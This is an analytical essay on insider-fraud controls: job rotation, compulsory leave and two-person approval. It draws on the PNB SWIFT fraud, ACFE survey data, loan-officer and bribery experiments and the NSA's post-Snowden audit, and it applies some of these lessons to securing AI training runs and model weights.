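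Shetty stayed at Brady House for seven years, although PNB's policy limited postings to three. The bank ordered his transfer three times but never carried it out. PNB's policy required internal auditors to comment when staff were not rotated, but they did not mention his overstay, according to a Reserve Bank inspection described in The Wire's *RBI Spotted a Bunch of Leaky Holes at PNB*. A successor in 2013 would have had to deal with letters falling due that were not in the ledger, which might have ended the scheme four years earlier unless the successor had agreed to continue it. Research on larger numbers of bank staff gives a better basis than this one case for judging how well rotation works.

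### What the Reserve Bank required

On 20 February 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (2018) said it had confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. The banks had acted on its advice to varying degrees, so it made the safeguards compulsory and set deadlines. Banks had to link SWIFT to their core ledgers by the end of April, according to Retail Banker International, and could issue a loan or guarantee only after recording it in those ledgers. In March the Reserve Bank stopped banks from issuing letters of undertaking for import credit.

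The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case* reported that PNB also changed its own procedures that February. Three different officers now had to create, verify and authorise each message, and clerks could no longer start one. Most messages then went to a new unit in Mumbai, where another officer compared them with the ledger. The unit kept a record of any message it rejected for auditors.

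The available evidence on the effect of these measures is about compliance, and it is discouraging. On 23 August 2018, almost four months after the deadline for linking the systems, the Reserve Bank sent PNB a formal notice for failing to comply with SWIFT controls. The Reserve Bank's inspection report for the financial year ending in March 2018 found that PNB had not widened its audits to reflect the fraud and was still lax about compulsory leave and rotation. PNB had asked more than 70 current and former employees to account for their conduct but had not concluded any of the cases by late 2018.

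None of this shows whether fraud fell. The ban on letters of undertaking makes that harder to determine, since the ban alone could explain the absence of another fraud of this type. The argument for linking the systems is still strong, because linking them removes the step that Shetty allegedly skipped and does not depend on a busy employee remembering to compare two lists.

The third officer is a weaker safeguard than the unit in Mumbai, because three colleagues who answer to the same manager and know one another's passwords can fail in the same way as two. The officer in Mumbai works elsewhere and can stop a message that has no matching debt in the ledger. A second approval protects only if the second person is independent of the first, sees an independent record and cannot be impersonated. At an AI company, an engineer who wants to retrain a model should therefore need approval from someone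 outside their chain of command, who confirms it with a security key that the engineer cannot use. A third person should regularly check that each training run in the servers' log was approved, because a list of approvals will not include a run that nobody approved.

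## Rotation and compulsory leave: fraud records, loan officers and a bribery experiment

Many frauds need constant upkeep. Kerviel took hardly any holiday during his, and Shetty allegedly ran his during a posting that he overstayed by four years. Mandatory rotation and compulsory leave interrupt that upkeep by putting someone else at the desk.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 and stated which of 18 controls the defrauded employer had at the time.

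The median loss was $65,000 at employers with rotation or compulsory leave and $128,000 at those with neither. The median fraud lasted 8 months with the control and 12 months without it. Only 27% of all the defrauded employers had the control, and 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees did. The table compares it with four of the other controls.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
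|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 and 12 months |

All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, which is a reason for caution, especially since nobody assigned the controls at random. Writing a code of conduct, for example, is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud. More likely, employers that have such codes are also better managed in other ways, which might explain much of the difference in losses, and the same may be true of employers that rotate their staff. Employer size alone cannot explain much of it, since the median loss varied only from $100,000 to $126,000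 across ACFE's four size groups.

The sample also leaves out every fraud that a control prevented. Suppose compulsory leave deters nine out of ten would-be thieves at a bank. The survey would include only the tenth, as a fraud at a bank that had the control. To find out whether leave makes fraud rarer, a researcher would need to know how many employers without a fraud require it, but ACFE surveyed only investigators of completed cases. Undetected frauds are missing too. If leave exposes small thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, these enter the data as short frauds with small losses and lower the median. Exposing them would be a benefit, but a different one from halving the loss from a given fraud.

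ACFE also counts rotation and leave as one control, although they work on different timescales. The typical fraud in the survey lasted a year, so rotating people every three years would come too late to interrupt many frauds, while two weeks of leave every year would often come in time. Leave may therefore account for more of the difference than rotation does, but the figures don't separate the two. Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls, so the figures can't be used to compare it with either one.

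Examiners did note when a culprit had refused to take holidays. The median loss in those cases was $250,000 and the median duration was 18 months, compared with $104,000 and 12 months for all cases. This fits the idea that some frauds would be discovered if the culprit were away, but the examiners already knew the person was guilty, and many honest employees also skip their holidays.

Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone culprit, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. Accomplices may help a thief get past controls, as ACFE suggests, but a large scheme may also need more people. Just under half of the accomplices were fellow employees, and most of the others were suppliers or customers. Dividing a task among staff does not prevent one of them from working with an outsider.

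Examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of the cases, second only to a lack of controls (33%). The share was about a fifth whether the culprit was a junior employee, a manager or an executive. But median losses rose with rank, from $50,000 for employees to $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives, whose frauds also lasted longest, at 23 months. Losses also rose with length of service, from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after ten years. This is not clear evidence for rotation, because ACFE measured time with the employer, not time in one post, and people who stay for a decade tend to have more authority.

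### Loan officers who expected a successor

A bank that rotates its staff on a fixed schedule offers a better test, because the date of a move doesn't depend on anyone's performance. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, used records from a multinational bank's Argentine business, covering 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2010.

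Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and graded each month how likely the firm was to repay. An officer who gave a bad grade was therefore admitting that a loan under their care had gone wrong. The grades ran from 1 (safest) to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for firms already in default, so the officer had discretion over grades 1 to 3.

The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. It did not always follow this rule, but a pairing that reached its 34th month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. The researchers tracked the officers' grades as the three-year limit approached. Argentina's central bank kept a register of the grades that other banks gave the same firms, so the researchers could separate changes in an officer's candour from changes in a firm's health.

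During the first two years, the grades became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms graded 2 were no more likely to default than firms graded 1, after allowing for the other banks' grades. By the end of the third year, with a move imminent, the officers had started to downgrade the weak firms, and firms graded 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms graded 1.

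Two further comparisons make it likely that the prospect of rotation caused this. The same pattern appeared among officers who ended up keeping their clients, so the threat of a successor was enough. And the bank's second set of grades, which a computer calculated from accounts and repayment history without any judgement by the officer, showed no such pattern.

The officers had good reason to hide bad news, and then to reveal it before their successors did. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If the successor exposed the problem, the damage to the first officer's career was at least twice as great. A downgrade made in the first six months did not hurt the successor's own career.

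Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a small model in which half the officers are skilled. A skilled officer's client is financially healthy with probability *p*, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − *p*. If the client is in trouble, a skilled officer notices with probability *q* and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. Both *p* and *q* are greater than one half. An officer who reports trouble tells the bank that the client is in trouble, which suggests a lack of skill, and that the officer noticed, which suggests skill. When *p* is greater than *q*, the first is stronger evidence, so the officer has a motive to keep quiet.

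A successor changes the calculation. The bank does not know whether the successor is skilled, so the chance that this person notices the trouble is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½

The successor did not make the loan and will report whatever they find. An officer who stays silent therefore has a 50% chance of looking bad at both lending and noticing problems. For many values of *p* and *q*, reporting the trouble first becomes the better choice.

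This is strong evidence that rotation can make people more honest about their own work, but the officers were concealing poor loans, not stealing. Someone who faces prison may not confess just because a successor is due. The study also found no effect among the oldest quarter of the officers, whose reputations were already settled, so a company should not expect the same effect on its most established staff. The bank had only a three-year rule, so the results do not show whether two years or five would work better.

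Since the threat of being moved was enough to change behaviour, the researchers suggest that an employer could move fewer people by choosing them at random. Everyone would still have to consider that a successor might take over their work, but the employer would lose less experience.

### Crop loans that outlasted the officer

A later study, *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020), found that rotation made lending worse. It examined crop loans at a state-controlled Indian bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. Farmers repaid each loan in a single sum after exactly twelve months, so a loan that an officer made in the final months of a posting fell due under the successor.

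Default rates were 10% higher for loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term than for earlier loans, 18% higher for the last three months and 22% higher for the final month. Bhowal and colleagues attribute this to the bank not knowing which officer to blame. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so an officer had to rely on local knowledge and a judgement of character. When a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the officer who made it had chosen badly or the successor had been slow to collect, so both could take less care.

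The researchers considered whether the new officers' inexperience was the cause. They looked at loans that were due to pass to a successor but did not, because the original officer stayed longer than expected. These loans also did worse than loans the officer had always expected to manage to the end, which suggests that officers took less care from the start when they thought someone else would be responsible for the outcome.

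Rotation did improve behaviour in one respect. Officers near the end of a posting were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. A past default was in the bank's records, so a successor could find and report it. This helps reconcile the Indian results with the Argentine ones. In Argentina, the successor could check the previous officer's work against loan files and regular interest payments. For most of the crop loans, the successor had nothing comparable to check.

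The lesson also applies to the people who choose an AI model's training data. The effects of a bad choice may not appear until months later, after the person who made it has moved on. Unless the company keeps a record of who added which data and why, that person and their successor can each blame the other. With such a record, the successor can find a problem and has a reason to report it early.

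### A bribery game with changing partners

Rotation may also break up collusion between an insider and an outsider. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation*.

Students played the parts of firms and officials for thirty rounds, using an invented currency, talers, that they could exchange for cash. In each round a firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, and paid a fixed fee of 2 talers to make the offer. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the gift. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance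 of discovery, which made both players forfeit everything they had earned and leave the game. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

If the official accepts a bribe of 6 talers and makes the corrupt decision, the firm ends up with 56 − 2 − 6 = 48 talers and the official with 30 + 18 = 48. Each gains 12 compared with an honest round, while the others together lose 48. But once the official has the money, the honest decision pays 36 + 18 = 54, 6 more than the corrupt one. An official who will never knowingly meet this firm again should therefore take the bribe and still decide honestly, and a firm that foresees this should not pay. If the same two people meet every round, an official who cheats the firm risks losing later bribes.

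Abbink had the computer form new pairs of firms and officials in each round, and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which 18 pairs stayed together under otherwise identical rules. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, a drop of 44%. Officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% in the fixed pairs. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to do what the firm wanted.

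The comparison isolates the effect of changing partners better than any record of real bribery could, but it tests an extreme form of rotation. No ministry changes its officials after every decision, and a real firm can ask around about a new official, whereas these students did not know whom they were facing. They played for about 36 marks each (roughly €18), with no career at stake, and would lose only the afternoon's earnings if discovered. The size of the reduction is therefore a poor guide to what an employer should expect, though the direction is believable.

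Later experiments mostly also found that rotation reduces corruption, at least among officials. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) examined officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren ran a version of the game in two countries for *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*. Officials in both countries became less likely to return a favour when their partners changed. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but rotation had less effect on Chinese firms. Bühren attributed the difference to social norms in China that led firms to expect even a stranger to reciprocate.

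### Customs officers and corrupt networks

Evidence from real offices is scarce and much weaker. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, looked at customs services, where officers can let goods through unchecked or reduce a trader's bill. The best result came from Moldova, which moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After the service replaced 80% of the staff at its Cahul office, that office reportedly collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. The customs service itself supplied this figure, which covers only one week. Trade may also have picked up, or the new officers may have been on their best behaviour.

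In Serbia, rotation of customs officers during the 1990s failed because corrupt networks soon adapted to the new border crossings. A customs division in Shenzhen, China, remained corrupt after several rounds of rotation. According to a press report, it had copied the bribery practices of other divisions. If many offices are corrupt, a transferred officer can arrive somewhere with the same arrangements already in place, and rotation then spreads knowledge of how to cheat.

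U4 also describes an economic model in which rotation can increase corruption. A trader who can no longer build a relationship with one officer may pay a middleman who knows all of them, and the middleman makes bribery easier for everyone else. These examples show that the successor has to come from outside the corrupt group, just as PNB's second approver had to be independent of the first, but they don't establish how often rotation fails.

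Rotation rules also differ in whom they cover. Among European Union border agencies, Estonia's and Lithuania's required only high-ranking officials to rotate, while Poland's and Bulgaria's exempted them. Judging by the cost of executives' frauds in ACFE's survey, exempting the top ranks removes the control where potential losses are greatest.

*It Takes a Village Election* (Bazzi, Hilmy and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for replacing the people in charge. It found that when an Indonesian village elected a new leader, its officials were less likely to have ties to past or present village officials, and public services improved. But voters chose these leaders, and a new leader with a mandate may change much more than a colleague who rotates in on a fixed schedule.

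### What rotation costs

The most obvious drawback of rotation is the loss of expertise. Heinzel and Tobin's *Managing Turnover*, a plan for a survey of World Bank staff, collects earlier research on what organisations lose when people move. Much of what an experienced project leader knows isn't written down, and local partners have to build trust with each newcomer. Earlier studies linked changes of project leader at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank to weaker results. Heinzel and Tobin had also found that unexpected departures at the World Bank were associated with worse purchasing practices and more formal complaints.

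These findings concern turnover in general, and leaders may leave because a project is in trouble, so the findings probably overstate the harm from a planned move. World Bank staff stay in an assignment for at least three years and should seek a new one by the fifth year. After the seventh, managers help to move them. A predictable timetable gives people time to prepare a handover, but it also gives a dishonest employee time to hide evidence, which is an argument for making some moves at random, as Hertzberg and colleagues suggest.

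An AI company would feel the loss of expertise keenly if only a few of its engineers understood how it trains or stores its largest models. It also faces a cost that matters less to a bank: each rotation gives another person sensitive access. Suppose that anyone who holds a post with access to model weights has a 1% chance of being willing to copy them, independently of the others. One person in the post for twelve years gives a 1% chance of a willing thief. Four people who each hold it for three years give

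1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The assumption is crude, because someone who starts out honest may fall into debt or come under pressure during twelve years. But stealing weights takes only one opportunity and, unlike Kerviel's false trades, does not have to be kept going, so rotation is a poor protection for them. A company that rotates staff anyway should cancel the previous holder's access on the day of the move, so that the number of people who can reach the weights does not grow.

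Rotation makes more sense for abuses that an insider has to maintain, such as feeding biased examples into successive training runs or repeatedly restoring a hidden line in a system prompt. The person who takes over needs access to the training data queue and the edit history, but not necessarily to the weights.

Compulsory leave could expose the same abuses with less loss of expertise, since the expert returns after two weeks. But neither the loan-officer studies nor the bribery games tested it, and ACFE's survey does not separate it from rotation. The case for leave rests mainly on the reasoning that some schemes collapse without daily attention, which holds only if the absent person cannot keep the scheme going remotely. A bank can suspend a trader's login. An AI company would also have to suspend the agents that run under an engineer's account, because they could otherwise continue the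 scheme while the engineer is away.

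## Laboratory experiments on whether two people are more honest than one

An approver, unlike a successor, can stop an abuse before it happens, but only if they are willing to refuse. Governments and anti-corruption bodies widely recommend the four-eyes principle, but Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, could find no evidence that it works. He and other researchers have since run laboratory experiments on how people behave when a dishonest act requires two of them.

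### Pairs who share the gain

In the best-known experiment, Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of people in Germany play twenty rounds of a dice game. In each round, player A rolled a die in private and typed in the result. Player B saw the number A reported, rolled another die in private and reported the result. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two fours paid €4 to each. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

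Honest players would match in one round out of six, or about 3.3 rounds out of 20. The 20 pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches (81.5%). Players in both roles lied. The A players' reports averaged 5.0 instead of the expected 3.5, and half of the B players reported a match in every round. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported an average of 11 matches (55%), so having a partner made people less honest.

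The result depended on how the partners were paid. When B received a flat €1 per round whether or not the numbers matched, matches fell to 8.3, fewer than people reported when working alone. That was still more than twice the number expected from honest reporting, so some B players lied only to benefit A. Matches fell by almost the same amount when A received the flat payment instead, even though B alone decided whether the numbers matched.

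An approver on a fixed salary is closer to the B player with the flat payment, while a reviewer whose bonus depends on the same product launch as the engineer's is closer to a partner with an equal share.

Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain with 236 people and got similar results, even when they doubled the payments. Other researchers have mostly found smaller effects. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, reran the version with equal pay and found the same pattern, but weaker. They thought this was partly because their participants had a background in psychology, while the original participants had one in economics. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, seated the partners face to face and still found that collaboration increased dishonesty.

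Participants cheated little in the newest variant. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, told participants in Hungary that they were playing with someone at another university, though a computer played A. The median participant reported 3 matches in 20, about what honesty would produce. The median rose to 4 or 5 when a win also sent a small donation to charity. Whether the partner seemed to be lying made no significant difference. Participants may have suspected that no real partner would benefit, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people do for a colleague they know.

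### One official or two

Schikora's experiment is closer to maker-checker because it gave each official a veto. His 192 participants in Munich played a game much like Abbink's for ten rounds with the same partners. An official who accepted a bribe could do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units of the game's currency, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either four other participants or Doctors Without Borders, which received a smaller donation as a result. An official could also keep the bribe and do nothing in return, which cost the public only 4.

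In some sessions, two officials decided jointly. Each chose separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If they could not agree after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

Suppose that a single official does the favour in 25% of rounds, as Schikora's did. If two officials made up their minds independently, both would agree in only

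0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%

of rounds. In fact corrupt deals succeeded in 47% of rounds when each of the two officials received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it.

Many officials who could have blocked a deal gave in. When the two officials disagreed at first, the deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% of the time with split ones. Schikora also classified the 132 statements the officials exchanged. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% were about keeping or increasing the bribes.

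Pairs and single officials did not differ significantly in how often they turned a bribe down. The gap arose after they accepted, when single officials more often kept the money without granting the favour. Pairs were better at seeing that a briber who gets the favour will pay again, and they rewarded large bribes but not small ones. Adding a second official therefore made the corrupt relationship more stable, which is harmful, but the single officials had not been especially honest.

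The experiment also made collusion easy. The bribe reached both officials automatically, so neither had to approach a colleague who might be shocked, and they had no one to report it to. Only 28 pairs of officials took part, and average earnings were about €14. The experiment is better evidence that a veto can fail than of how often it would fail in an office.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. The principle had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A second opinion may have restrained the bribers more than it restrained the officials in Munich because bribers have to give up their own money first, while the officials were deciding about money already on offer.

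### Why the results differ

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. To compare 21 different tasks, they converted each group's result into a score. For a group that reported at least as much as honesty would produce, the score is

(group's report − expected honest report) ÷ (highest possible report − expected honest report)

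In the paired dice game, honest players earn €0.58 each per round on average, and the most they can earn is €6. A pair that reports two fours earns €4 each, which is (4 − 0.58) ÷ (6 − 0.58) = 63% of the way from the honest average to the maximum. The average across all treatments was 36%. In the versions that paid both players equally, player B reported a match in 52% of rounds, so the 81.5% in the original experiment was unusually high.

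The overall average combines very different results, such as 9% for one puzzle task and 33% for the paired dice game. The research blog Data Colada objected to an earlier meta-analysis of lying, arguing that such tasks are too different to combine meaningfully. The same objection applies here, so the comparisons between types of experiment are more useful than the average.

Leib and colleagues found no significant difference in lying between groups with equal pay and groups with unequal pay. This seems to contradict the first dice experiment, but the unequal-pay category mixes partners who earn different amounts from a lie with partners who earn nothing extra from it. The second arrangement cut lying in Germany and Britain, and an employer would want it for approvers.

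Repeated contact has a clearer effect. Lying increased over the rounds, and partners' behaviour was correlated. When player A reported a six every time, 68% of B players reported a match every time, compared with 26% when A did not. This may be partly because B learns what A will tolerate. The effect of repeated contact is consistent with the bribery games in which changing partners reduced corruption, although Mokos and colleagues found no increase in cheating over twenty rounds.

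Evidence on whether communication increases dishonesty is mixed. Mokos and colleagues describe an experiment in which an optional anonymous chat before reporting a die roll rapidly increased cheating. *Communication increases collaborative corruption* (2024) reports a similar result, judging by its title. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, found no significant effect on bribe-takers. Schikora's officials could all send messages if they kept disagreeing, so his results cannot separate the effect of talking from that of deciding together.

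People also lied less when the lie hurt another participant or a charity instead of the experimenter, with scores about 17 percentage points lower. This reduction came from tasks in which everyone reported at the same time. There was no significant reduction when one person acted and another followed, as in maker-checker. Reminding approvers whom a misused model could hurt may still be worthwhile, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

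This research has limited use for an employer. Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody faced punishment for lying, so the results are weak evidence about approvers who fear dismissal or prison. Only one of the 123 treatments had a second person check whether the first had been honest, and in that treatment the first person could pay for approval. Groups scored 47% in laboratories but 13% in field studies, perhaps because people who sign up for paid experiments care more about the money.

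### The price of a checker

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models collusion as a bribe that an employer can outbid. The employer cannot tell whether a worker's task is hard or easy, but a supervisor sometimes finds proof that it is easy and that the worker could produce more. The worker would pay the supervisor to hide that proof. Because the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, the employer can prevent the deal by paying more for the proof than the worker can offer to hide it.

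A simplified version for an approver, with the risk of exposure added, is

*R* + *qL* > *B*

Here *R* is the reward for reporting the maker, *B* is the largest bribe the maker can afford, *q* is the chance that someone later exposes the collusion, and *L* is what the approver would then lose. Suppose the maker can pay $100,000 and exposure would cost the approver $400,000 in lost earnings and fines. With a 10% chance of exposure, the approver's expected loss is $40,000, so the reward must exceed $60,000. If later audits raise the chance to 30%, the expected loss is $120,000, and the approver has no financial reason to collude even without a reward.

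*R* has to be the amount the approver can realistically expect. In a bribery experiment described in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), a monitor must pay to report a bribe, and the report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. Whistleblowers may face similar odds. If a company promises $60,000 but pays only half the time, the promise is worth at most $30,000, minus the value of any harm that reporting does to the approver's career.

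A maker can also pay the checker not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this case. A checker who never opened the file has no proof to hide and can later plead carelessness. Sometimes no payment is needed. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which top managers chose to ignore the fraud. A company can make it harder to skip the review by recording whether the checker opened the material and for how long.

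The model assumes that approvers decide by weighing financial gains and losses, but some B players lied when only their partner gained, and a frightened subordinate may approve without being paid. A foreign government might also pay more for a frontier model's weights than any company would offer as a reward. For such assets, the company has to make exposure much more likely or reduce what any two people can release together.

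### An illustration: fifty people with access

Suppose that fifty people can make a dangerous change to a model and that each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one person turns is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The chance that exactly one does is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 4.76%. Subtracting this from the 4.88% chance that at least one does leaves about 0.12% for two or more. If people turned malicious independently and a harmful change needed two of them, a second approval would cut the risk by a factor of about forty. The table shows the risk under less favourable assumptions.

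| What a malicious insider needs | Chance per year that someone succeeds |
|---|---|
| No approval | 4.9% |
| A colleague who has also turned malicious | 0.12% |
| One approver, whom the insider can recruit one time in ten | 0.5% |
| Any one of five such approvers, approached in turn | 2.0% |
| An approver who waves through 95% of requests | 4.6% |

People who add a second signature tend to have the 0.12% figure in mind, but it holds only if the two signers act independently, and Schikora's officials were far from independent. The last row matters most in practice, because an approver who hardly reads the requests removes almost all of the benefit, even without meaning any harm.

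The row with five approvers shows the risk of letting the insider choose which approver to ask. The chance that at least one of the five agrees is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. This assumes that those who refuse stay silent. If they report the approach, the insider may not get to ask a second approver.

### Five ways a second approval fails

An approval can fail through recruitment, deception, coercion, habit or impersonation. The remedy for one may do nothing for another.

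Recruitment means the approver knowingly joins in. Software can make this harder by drawing the approver at random after the maker has submitted the request, so the maker doesn't know beforehand whom to recruit. The pool has to be large, because if only three engineers are qualified, the maker can befriend them all. Protecting people who report wrongdoing makes every recruitment attempt riskier. Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing if they come forward, which would give a recruited approver a way out. But *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) includes both leniency and the four-eyes principle among its examples of how anti-corruption practices can be costly or even counterproductive.

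An approver whom the maker deceives is honest but misinformed, as Kerviel's checkers were. Assigning approvers at random does not help, since the maker can tell any of them the same story. The approver needs a record that the maker cannot edit and enough expertise to understand it.

A coerced approver knows or suspects that something is wrong but fears the consequences of refusing. The remedy is an approver from another reporting line. Protected reporting also helps, provided the reports go to someone outside the maker's chain of command.

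These remedies can work against each other. An approver from a distant department is harder to recruit or frighten but easier to fool, because they know less about the work. A company could have a specialist other than the requester explain the request to the approver.

Approvers start approving out of habit when almost every request is legitimate. Auditing a sample of approvals afterwards gives them a reason to keep reading. If an auditor re-examines a random 10% of approvals and always recognises a bad one, a single harmful request has a 10% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Like rotation, sampling therefore works much better against repeated abuse than against a single theft. The company can also insert test requests that should be refused and count how many are approved. Requiring approval for fewer trivial requests would leave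 approvers more time for the serious ones.

If one person impersonates the approver, which is one possible explanation for the PNB approvals, no second person is involved, and the measures against recruitment or coercion don't help. The company should give each approver a personal security key and notify them through a separate channel whenever the system records an approval in their name. An approver notified of a request they have never seen can then raise the alarm.

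## Two-person control at the NSA and over nuclear weapons

The person who manages an organization's user accounts is best placed to impersonate a colleague. Edward Snowden could do this at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. After he gave journalists many of its secret documents in 2013, the agency announced that its administrators would have to work in pairs. American nuclear forces have used two-person control for decades, with much stricter rules about who can form a pair.

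### What an administrator could reach

Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii who ran the NSA's SharePoint, a system for sharing documents. His job was to move data, and he had access to thumb drives and other tools, according to the agency's director, Keith Alexander, in DVIDS's *Alexander*, a Defense Department news report. Intelligence officials told NBC News that he could also create and alter user profiles and use them to log in to the classified network. According to an account quoted in Privacy SOS's *NSA can't trust 'brilliant' people, will replace sysadmins with computer programs*, he used this ability to open files as if he were a senior official.

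An administrator has to create accounts, change permissions and copy files between servers, but seldom needs to read the files. Unless the software separates these powers, anyone who can maintain the system can also read the files. In Clark and Wilson's terms, Snowden could edit the list of who may do what, so limiting each analyst to the files they needed did little to restrain him.

A spy in Snowden's job could have copied the same files, so the lesson for security is the same even if his disclosures served the public, as many people think they did.

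Alexander announced two main remedies. The first was a "two-man rule", under which an administrator could access or move important information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to change. The second remedy was to cut the agency's system administrators, who numbered about 1,000 according to The Washington Times (2013), by about 90%. The Washington Times reported in August 2013 that a cloud system would take over much of their work, which Alexander thought machines could probably do better.

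The cut could have reduced the risk a great deal. With the same invented 0.1% yearly chance of turning malicious as in the earlier example of fifty people, the chance that at least one administrator does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with 1,000 administrators

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% with 100 administrators

The calculation leaves out how much each person can take. The hundred who remain would control the software that replaced the others, so each might be able to do more damage.

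### What the auditors found in 2016

Congress ordered a review of the reforms, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report remained secret until June 2017, when the Pentagon released a redacted version in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

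The NSA drew up 40 measures after a contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Its director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General chose seven that dealt with the greatest risks and visited four sites in the first half of 2016.

| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
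|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove access they did not need | Effective |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place |
| Monitor what users with special access do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of users with special access | Not effective |
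| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

At three of the four sites, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked. The NSA also lacked guidance on managing the keys and did not sufficiently oversee people inside the rooms. Requiring two people at the door achieves little if either can then open any rack while the other looks away. It also does not restrain an administrator who logs in from a desk. Two-stage authentication makes it harder to use someone else's account, but the agency had not extended it to all its high-risk users.

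The NSA did worse at reducing special access. Before the leak, it did not know how many people had such access. It had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet and no longer had the file. In the summer of 2013 it cancelled access for some users, made them reapply and reported a reduction. The number with special access then rose steadily until at least May 2016.

A report like this can be misleading. Suppose an agency guesses that 1,000 people have special access. It cancels everyone's access, and 700 people reapply and get it back. The agency can report a 30% cut, although the true starting number may have been 750. If it approves another 200 people over the next two years, it will have 900, which may be more than it started with.

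The NSA made a similar mistake with the staff who could move data on removable media. Its list of these staff had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 it made everyone reapply. The number of requests was below an estimate that the agency could not support, and it declared the measure complete. The number of approved staff rose throughout the following year.

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA official told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks. Officials wrote the internal reports on some measures after declaring them complete. The NSA replied that it had to move quickly after the leak, that no organisation can eliminate insider risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". The auditors accepted the first two points, but still thought the agency should have planned how to measure success.

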